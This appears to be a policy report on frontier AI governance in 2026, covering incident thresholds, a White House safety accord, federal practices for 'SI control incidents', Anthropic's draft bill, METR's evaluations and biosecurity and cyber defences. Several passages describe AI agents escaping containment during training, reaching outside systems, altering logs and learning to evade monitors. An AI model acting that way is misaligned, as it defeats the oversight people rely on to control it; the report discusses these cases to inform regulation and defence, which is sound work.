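| RAISE Act, final version | The same as SB 53 | The same as SB 53 | Yes |
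| RAISE Act, as first passed in June 2025 | At least 100 killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | No |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill, October 2026 | More than 50 killed or severely injured | More than $1 billion | Yes |
| Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 | Thousands of deaths | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No |

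The EU's definition has a much lower threshold than OpenAI's because it sets what a company has to report, while OpenAI uses its own to choose which abilities to prepare for, years ahead.

Besides meeting the size threshold, a cyberattack counts under SB 53 only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If the gang had directed each step, the same 57 casualties would fall outside the definition. This is strange, because most hackers who use AI still make the main decisions themselves, as the spies in Anthropic's 2025 report did. Help with a biological weapon, however, counts even when a person is in charge throughout.

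Anthropic's draft would instead let the government block a model only if the danger was both foreseeable and imminent. After the attack on the hospitals, the government would therefore have to show that another attack was coming.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding". Each company promises four layers of control:

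1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it breaks into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

OpenAI and Anthropic already had most of what the accord calls for. It matters more for companies with less detailed frameworks, such as Meta and xAI, whose leaders have now publicly accepted outside evaluation. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no common auditor or testing method. The companies will meet to agree on standards, and none of the four layers requires them to publish anything. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, also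 treats the accord as voluntary.

### Ten practices for agents that break out

On 16 October, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten practices for handling incidents while training or testing AI agents. The agencies used the term "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "AI" because Trump had ordered the government to do so.

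According to the National Law Review, the agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. The definition does not require anyone to be hurt. The Hugging Face breach clearly fits it, although it may not fit California's definition. Cases in which an agent follows an attacker's hidden instructions do not count, because somebody instructed the agent. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that could easily have become an incident.

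The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. A developer should expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in its systems, so it should give them as little access as possible and send all their internet traffic through a monitored gateway. It should test its monitors by attacking them, since an agent's output may contain content designed to disable them. After an incident, it should stop the affected agents automatically, pause similar ones, and keep the logs and copies of the model that investigators will need.

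Before restarting, the developer should replay the agent's actions to confirm that the new controls would have caught them. This test is sensible, but it covers only the route an agent has already used. The second escape at OpenAI, in September, came through an error in the network settings, and the advice to expect such errors would have helped more than a replay.

The agencies also warn that recovering from an incident that happens during training can do harm. If a developer simply penalises the behaviour its monitors caught, the model may learn to evade the monitors instead of stopping the behaviour. The agencies recommend recovery methods that neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect.

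Under the practices, developers should tell everyone whose systems an agent compromised, and may then share details with NIST and the National Security Agency. The practices are voluntary, but lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect them to become a benchmark for whether a company behaved reasonably, which could matter in lawsuits and insurance contracts.

### The administration's case against binding rules

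Trump has vowed not to "stifle" AI, which he says will eclipse the Industrial Revolution. His administration argues that the United States leads in AI because its companies have been free to build, and that each company is responsible for developing its technology safely and earning public trust. It cites the accord as evidence that they can. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", and his adviser David Sacks wrote that they were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The administration also objects to state AI laws, which it says burden companies with many different sets of rules, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court.

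The accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

An article in Lawfare argues that laws regulating AI entrench the large companies that can best afford to comply, which leaves the public with fewer new products, and that laws introduced as experiments tend to become permanent. In Reason, the policy analyst Mittelsteadt supports a single national transparency rule and warns that 50 state versions could make AI models harder to understand.

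The strongest argument for voluntary measures is their speed. The accord and the ten practices both appeared within three months of the Hugging Face breach, while Congress passed nothing. The agencies can also revise their advice as soon as AI agents find a new way to escape. The objection about large companies is weaker, because the main duties in California and New York fall only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

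A more basic problem with the argument from trust is that it relies on customers to punish a company whose product harms them, but the victims of an escaped agent or an engineered disease may never have bought anything from the developer. One careless company can also cause a disaster even if the others behave well. Amodei makes this argument for legislation, and he called the accord only "a start" when he signed it.

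### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published proposals for a federal law. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argued that voluntary commitments and federal expertise already provided many of the building blocks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI had specified in much more detail how federal law would override state law than how risk would be measured or assessors chosen. Anthropic called for independent tests and for penalties tied to global revenue, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic wanted state laws to stay in force unless Congress passed something at least as strict.

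That summer, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support overriding state laws. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan agreed partly because of what Claude Mythos could do in cybersecurity. Their bill would require outside evaluations, set standards for the evaluators and give a federal agency considerable power to write rules.

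On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* describes how the bill would work. Developers would publish frameworks and reports, as in California, and hire evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it. To stop the model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could stop a model on its own.

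Many supporters of AI safety were furious. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, sets out their main objections:

- Evaluators could certify themselves. Since developers would choose and pay them, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete by offering cheap, undemanding audits.
- The judge would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Calvin points out that the draft does not mention the harm of leaving the model in use.
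- State legislatures and courts could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk, so stopping one might become harder than it is now.
- Commerce could not set standards for evaluators or for what makes a model safe, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

Hashim also says the draft has good provisions on security, escaped models and automated research. Bullock called it "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other developers had offered. He thinks the limits on government power may be defensible, because a president with the power to shut down models could use it against a company he dislikes (quoted in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*).

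Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports that the administration banned Anthropic from Pentagon contracts in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. These actions gave the company good reason to want a judge involved, but they do not explain why the draft would have let evaluators certify themselves.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted. He promised to make clearer that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a developer can shut down its models. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reprints his response, and Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) also reports the planned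 revision.

### Amodei's five principles

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei asked for something much stronger. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes that a federal law should contain five elements, which Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) summarises at length:

1. **Risk assessments** before a developer trains a new frontier model or uses it internally, with public disclosure of serious incidents.
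2. **Compulsory tests** by the government or organisations it licenses. The government could block training and internal use as well as release.
3. **Embedded evaluators** who work inside every frontier company.
4. **A waiting period**, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a developer can use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.
5. **Pacing**, in which an agency sets capability thresholds and blocks any model that passes one without the required safeguards.

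Amodei names CAISSI, the government's testing centre (formerly CAISI), as a suitable agency for the fifth. That proposal would turn the basic design of the safety frameworks into law, but an agency would replace the company at the weakest step, deciding whether to go ahead.

The waiting period would slow a fast research cycle more than a slow one. Suppose a developer needs 120 days to build each model with help from the previous one. A 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 210 days and reduce output from three generations a year to fewer than two. If AI later cut the building time to 30 days, the same wait would reduce output from twelve generations a year to three. This effect suits a rule meant to prevent runaway progress. However, a developer could avoid the wait by releasing many small improvements, none of them "significantly more capable" on its own. It could also keep doing research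 with its previous model during the wait.

Critics say the plan serves Anthropic's own interests. Hot Air argues that Anthropic, its investors and their associates have funded most of the organisations able to act as evaluators, so compulsory evaluation would give Anthropic's allies access to its rivals. Much of the article relies on insinuation about people's private lives, but its concern about the evaluators' independence is fair. A law could address this by having the government choose and pay the evaluators.

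Hot Air also quotes the objection that the law would bind only American companies, while one Chinese model released in November scored just behind GPT-6 Astra on one index. According to Mathur, Amodei estimates that American models usually lead Chinese ones by six to 12 months. On that estimate, a 90-day wait would use up a quarter to half of the lead, and it would recur with each generation of models. Amodei relies on chip export controls to keep the lead from shrinking, so his proposal is much riskier without them.

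Others think Amodei asks for too little. He rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Under such a ban, lawmakers would not have to decide what pace of development is safe, but they would need a definition of superintelligence that a court could apply to a model before its training was finished.

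### Should federal law replace state law?

Anthropic has changed its position on whether federal law should override state AI laws. In June it told Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal one, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026). Its October draft would have overridden state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports in return for federal rules that critics considered weak. In November, according to thezvi, Amodei wrote that a federal law should be "primarily a floor", leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits.

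Companies have a case for one set of rules, because a developer that operates in Europe, New York and California may face three deadlines and two definitions for the same accident. But for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, this is mostly paperwork, and New York reduced the burden by copying much of California's law.

Replacing state law with federal law carries a larger risk, because a mistake in the federal law would be hard to correct. AI abilities change within months, while Congress may not return to a subject for years. The risk is much smaller if an agency can update the rules. The FRONTIER Act would override state laws on frontier AI but includes broad rule-making power, whereas Anthropic's draft would have overridden them without that power. A federal law that only required what California already requires would be a poor reason to give up the states' ability to do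 more.

A critic quoted by Hot Air says Anthropic's draft applied to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold and about a hundredth of what today's leading models use. A low threshold would extend the law to smaller developers and override state law for more models.

### Blocking training as well as release

A power to block release is simpler to design because the government can test a finished model, the company knows what it wants to sell, and officials do not need to follow secret research. A model in training also cannot harm the public if the developer contains it.

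The events of 2026 undermine that last point. OpenAI's agents reached other companies' systems during tests and training, long before release, and a thief could copy model weights at the same stage. If developers use each model to build the next, the most dangerous model may never go on sale. A regulator with power only over release would act too late in all of these cases.

Power over training is more open to abuse because so much of the evidence is secret. An official could stop a disfavoured company's work for months, and outsiders could not judge whether the danger was real. A reasonable compromise would let an agency halt a model's training at once for a fixed period, say 14 days, and require a judge to approve anything longer. The judge would have to weigh the danger of letting training continue against the harm of stopping it. Amodei now accepts that the government should be able to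 block training, subject to a defined administrative process, but he has not said how that process would work.

### What the new Congress could pass

Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. They will have at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and wants much stronger rules. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects the change of control to revive legislation that has largely stalled, though the White House may resist.

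| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees |
|---|---|---|
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | Up to 40 |

Several Republican senators, including Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, already want action on AI, so finding four is plausible, but finding eleven would be much harder. Wiblin expects the widest support for measures that fit worries about China, such as export controls and a requirement to protect model weights from theft. Some bills might require a company to fix its security before it trains a more powerful model, which would be a condition on training even if supporters presented it as a defence against spies.

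He also thinks majorities are possible for protecting whistleblowers, reporting incidents to Congress and requiring a way to shut models down. Democrats could add funding for CAISSI to the annual defence bill, which presidents find hard to veto. The funding would matter because CAISSI would need far more staff before it could set thresholds or test every frontier model. Congress can also question developers under oath without passing a law.

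Amodei's full plan has much poorer prospects. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that people outside Anthropic received it coolly. Wiblin thinks Congress could override a veto only after another shock at least as great as the Hugging Face breach. For now, the states set the binding American rules, and New York's law takes effect two days before the new Congress begins.

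## Outside testing and public defences

Many of the new laws and bills rely on outsiders to check what developers do. Few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and most of them need the developer's permission to access it. Public safety also depends on defences that no developer controls, since an attacker may get past a model's safeguards or use a model that has none.

### Government testers

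Britain's AISI and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, since renamed CAISSI), part of NIST, test frontier models under voluntary agreements. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American centre access to major new models before and after release.

Both companies later let the two bodies examine safeguards as well. In 2025, OpenAI showed AISI unreleased versions of its biological safeguards and gave it a model that rarely refused requests. AISI sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. The American centre found two flaws in ChatGPT agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

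AISI publishes many results under its own name, as it did for Mythos Preview. But neither AISI nor the American centre can force a company to hand over a model or delay a release. The European Commission has had such powers since August 2026. Open-weight models cannot be recalled after release, but anyone can download and test them, so the American centre needed nobody's consent to evaluate GLM-5.2.

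### What METR may see and say

METR started by reviewing documents. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. The following March, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Opus 4.6. Anthropic revised that report during the review, and METR published a review of each version so readers can compare them.

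For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of whether AI agents used inside a company might deliberately cause harm there. METR had access to company data, tested internal models and could read their written reasoning. It assessed whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. The companies could decide which private evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

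The terms have varied a good deal since then. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that Anthropic could have vetoed their review entirely.

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could see | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, February to March | Internal models, their reasoning and private evidence at four companies | Could withhold private evidence but not edit conclusions |
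| Review of Anthropic's misalignment claims, 20 October | Anthropic's internal Risk Report only | Could veto or redact, but did neither |
| Review of Anthropic's automated research claims, 5 November | The internal report, extensive company data and staff interviews | Could redact non-public information, and did |
| Team inside Anthropic, from October | Most systems open to Anthropic's own risk staff | Narrow redactions, no veto |

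A veto matters even if it is never used, because reviewers who know about it may soften their wording before anyone asks them to. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic's feedback led only to minor changes and did not alter any of their conclusions.

### METR's reviews of the Risk Reports

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) concluded in May that the report's evidence did not support this claim. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its employees used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

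Small surveys can miss a lot of disagreement. If all 15 people in a hypothetical survey say no, as many as 18% of the wider staff could still think yes (0.82^15 ≈ 0.05). People also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. Six months later, Anthropic declared that its research threshold had been crossed because of this kind of acceleration.

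METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do research independently in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields. After Anthropic had planned corrections, METR updated its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* but kept its criticism of the evidence.

In its November review of the August report, METR likewise accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR thought the public report understated the acceleration in AI development. METR confidently ruled out growth in computing power as the cause, and saw no shortage of computing power or data that would limit further progress. It also warned that the speed-up might apply only to tasks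 that a program or model can grade.

Readers cannot check the most worrying part of this. METR said that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show others how to go faster. That is a good reason to hide research methods, but it means the public must take METR's word that there are no obvious bottlenecks.

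There is some reason to believe METR. According to thezvi, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the researchers were not simply confirming what they already believed. But a finding of rapid progress was unlikely to hurt the image of a company about to sell shares.

The reviews also arrived late. The August report covered the situation up to 15 July, and METR's review of its research section came out 113 days later. If a model's time horizon doubles every four months, it would have nearly doubled by then.

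### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are meant to shorten that delay. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outsiders ongoing access, similar to that of employees, to check its safety practices, report incidents and assess its training methods as well as its finished models. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same.

Anthropic's programme began on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish without approval, subject to limited redactions, and can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing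 the redacted material. At OpenAI, four outside groups began assessing models in November.

METR has the best terms of any of Anthropic's evaluators. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the Virology Capabilities Test, is in that tier while it reviews the chapter on biological and chemical weapons in the August Risk Report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider rights after the review.

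That chapter needs an independent reviewer more than most. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic overlooked a gap in its classifiers for eleven months and raised its estimate of the past risk from known weapons. The company deserves credit for disclosing the gap, but an embedded evaluator might find this kind of fault earlier by checking whether a safeguard described in a report is actually switched on everywhere.

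Critics doubt that six people can do much of this. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Small teams can still find serious faults. METR says that in March one of its employees found several new weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring in three weeks. But if a small team finds nothing, there may still be faults in places it didn't check.

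In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR lacks independence and authority as well as staff. METR has disclosed that some employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's access, whereas a bank cannot remove its examiners. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review, but according to thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, it had not done so for the August report.

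Reviewers' lack of authority is a more serious problem than their social ties. Social ties may make a reviewer too kind, but METR has criticised Anthropic's evidence several times. However, METR has never had the power to make the company wait for an answer before it starts a training run.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR relies on donations and takes no payment for evaluations. In the six months to August 2026, it raised about $71 million in commitments. But AI companies give it free access and tokens, which it uses for its research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the developer and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR depends on developers at least a little, because it uses their free tokens for its daily engineering.

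Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is another of Anthropic's evaluators. Accenture raises the more familiar problem of a commercial firm that wants repeat business. In both cases the developer chooses who reviews it. To remove that choice, a levy could require every frontier developer to pay into a public fund, and a regulator would appoint the evaluators and set their terms.

More access also makes evaluators a target. Attackers stole one of METR's keys to public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Still, an evaluator that holds several companies' secrets needs protection comparable to what those companies have.

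### Grading from public evidence

The Future of Life Institute and SaferAI grade companies mainly on public information, so they do not depend on access. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, gives a panel of experts evidence on 35 indicators in six areas and combines their grades. Its December 2025 index gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies a D or D−.

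SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scores the text of safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. In late 2025, it gave twelve companies scores between 8% and 35%. A company that combined the best practices found in these frameworks would have scored only 52%.

SaferAI's method is easier for others to repeat, but well-drafted policies score higher under it. The Future of Life Institute also considers companies' conduct, but relies more on its panel's judgement. Both sets of grades came before Anthropic rewrote its policy and before the breaches of summer 2026, so they are a poor guide to where the companies stand now. Neither method could have found an eleven-month classifier gap that the company itself had missed.

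### What researchers could produce next

In biology, the most useful missing evidence would come from a laboratory trial with current models. It would need far more people than Active Site's trial, but several laboratories could share the work by running the same tasks and pooling their results. They should keep a group with only internet access as the baseline, and could test both novices and small teams that lack one specialist.

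Companies may already have relevant results. In a reply reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic has seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials". Anthropic could publish the trials' group sizes, success rates and uncertainty without describing the dangerous steps.

According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic wants evaluations to measure whether a model's answers make harm more or less likely, not just what the model can do. It also recommends testing models in long conversations, since users often extract harmful information gradually, and checking AI graders against human experts. These tests suit the product that customers use, but developers still need to know what the model could do without its safeguards.

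In July, METR set out the questions that an outside inquiry into a misbehaving agent should answer and the access it would need. Such an inquiry has to establish what the agent was trying to do, which is hard if the agent has altered its logs. METR therefore wants companies to protect their logging tools as carefully as other critical security systems.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence usually has to buy DNA, and the supplier can refuse to sell it. Suppliers that screen orders compare each sequence with databases of dangerous organisms and toxins. If a sequence matches, staff check whether the customer has a legitimate reason to order it. Screening works no matter which AI model the customer used, including one with its safeguards removed.

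The US government has used research funding to promote screening. Under a 2024 White House framework, federally funded researchers were to buy synthetic genetic material only from suppliers that screen orders. Suppliers would first check for dangerous stretches of at least 200 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, and from October 2026 for stretches of at least 50. Checking shorter stretches makes it harder to get a dangerous sequence past screening, but it also produces more matches with harmless organisms, so suppliers need more staff to examine the results.

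In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days and make compliance verifiable. Rules tied to federal money don't cover companies and individuals who pay for their own research, so he also asked for a separate strategy to cover them, including proposals for new laws where existing powers fell short.

Screening has other weaknesses besides coverage. Each supplier sees only its own orders, foreign suppliers might not screen, and some laboratories own machines that make short pieces of DNA on site. In an FBI-approved test in 2023, MIT researchers ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them.

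AI has also begun to make the matching less reliable. Microsoft scientists and their partners showed in 2025 that AI design tools could rewrite toxins so that screening software often failed to recognise them. The researchers warned the software's makers before publishing, and the updated software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work as toxins. Screening software therefore needs regular updates.

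### Detection and response to an outbreak

Screening reduces the number of attacks but cannot stop them all. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a plan from Harvard's Belfer Center, also covers detecting an outbreak, tracing its source, responding to it and keeping supply chains running. It uses COVID-19 as a stress test of existing monitoring and discusses how to fund and govern a better system.

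Early detection helps a great deal because infections multiply. If cases double every five days, finding an outbreak 20 days sooner means finding it with a sixteenth of the cases (2^4 = 16), when contact tracing might still work. But monitoring would achieve little unless hospitals, tests and decision-makers were ready for a response.

The plan's title reflects the hope that a country able to withstand an attack will be less tempting to attack. This is plausible for a government that wants a military advantage, but less so for someone who wants to kill as many people as possible and doesn't expect to survive. Quick detection and treatment would still save lives if they failed to deter such an attacker.

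The UK Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (24 October 2026) announced an independent nonprofit that will first work on earlier detection and on developing vaccines and treatments faster. The government is providing £100 million. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits and access to its relevant models, and Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support.

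Public money makes up one-third of the headline £300 million, and the announcement describes none of the companies' share as cash. Credits probably cost a developer less than their stated value. They can speed up the design of a vaccine, but they cannot pay for wastewater sampling, animal studies or a factory. The government's share, philanthropists whom ministers hope to attract, or existing health agencies will have to cover those costs.

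The laboratory mainly works on defence, so its funding creates less of a conflict of interest than company funding would for a safety evaluator. A conflict could still arise if its scientists found that a sponsor's model had made an attack easier and wanted to publish the result. The government has not yet published rules for that situation, though it says the laboratory will operate independently and have a scientific advisory committee.

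### Who fixes old software

Cyber defenders have a more immediate problem, because AI models already find flaws faster than people can repair them. OpenAI has argued for giving defenders early access to its best models, and in February it announced $10 million in API credits for them. The credits help defenders find flaws and write patches, but they do not cover a hospital's cost of testing a patch on an old scanner, or of replacing the scanner if its maker has gone out of business.

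Governments also have plenty of such equipment. Britain's National Audit Office reported in January 2025 that departments were running at least 228 outdated systems and that the government did not know how vulnerable they were. The US government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology, but about 80% of that goes to running and maintaining existing systems, which leaves little for replacing the ones that are hardest to protect.

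Makers could bear more of the cost. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, requires them to supply security updates for new products from December 2027, normally for at least five years. That should reduce the backlog in the 2030s, but it does much less for older products, which are mostly exempt unless their makers substantially change them. Open-source software is a different problem, because the volunteers who maintain it have no sales revenue to pay for repairs.

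A fair division of repair costs would probably have manufacturers pay for products they still support and taxpayers pay for essential public services. AI developers could contribute money as well as credits, because their models have shortened the time available for repairs. The payments should go through an independent fund. Otherwise, a company that sells security tools could decide which software gets fixed and favour customers who might buy more.

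Protecting old equipment is sometimes much cheaper than replacing it. A hospital can disconnect an old scanner from the internet and let it communicate only with the few machines it needs, a change that takes weeks. An attacker can still reach the scanner through one of those machines, but with more work.

### Do public defences matter more than limits on models?

The argument for putting public defences first is strong because limits on one company's model don't stop attackers who use an open-weight model or a stolen copy, or who need no AI. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also list cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation among the causes of biological risk, which classifiers don't affect. Competition also weakens the limits. Amodei says rivals sometimes win customers by advertising looser restrictions on biology than Anthropic's.

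The usual reply is that public defences take years to build, while a developer can switch on a classifier before releasing a model. To illustrate how much timing matters, suppose attacks would cause 100 units of harm a year without new precautions. Limits on models cut this by 60% in the first year and 20% in the second, then stop helping because open models have caught up. Public defences do nothing in the first year, then cut the harm by 20%, 40% and 60% over the next three years.

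| Year | No precautions | Limits only | Defences only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| 2 | 100 | 80 | 80 | 64 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 400 | 320 | 280 | 204 |

Defences alone do better than limits alone over four years and will keep working afterwards. But if the limits hold at full strength for one more year, the total for limits falls to 260 and they do better than defences, so the ranking depends on how quickly open models catch up. In cybersecurity, AISI estimates that this takes four to seven months, which favours defences, at least for organisations that can install repairs. The answer is less clear for the design of new biological weapons, where closed models may keep their lead for longer and a single success could do far more harm than a year's ordinary attacks.

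Some defences don't take years to put in place. Suppliers can start screening DNA orders with existing software, and owners can isolate old machines from the internet. Building a national monitoring system and new vaccine factories and replacing old public computers are much slower. Limits on models can allow time for these slower projects, provided that governments start paying for them while the limits still work.
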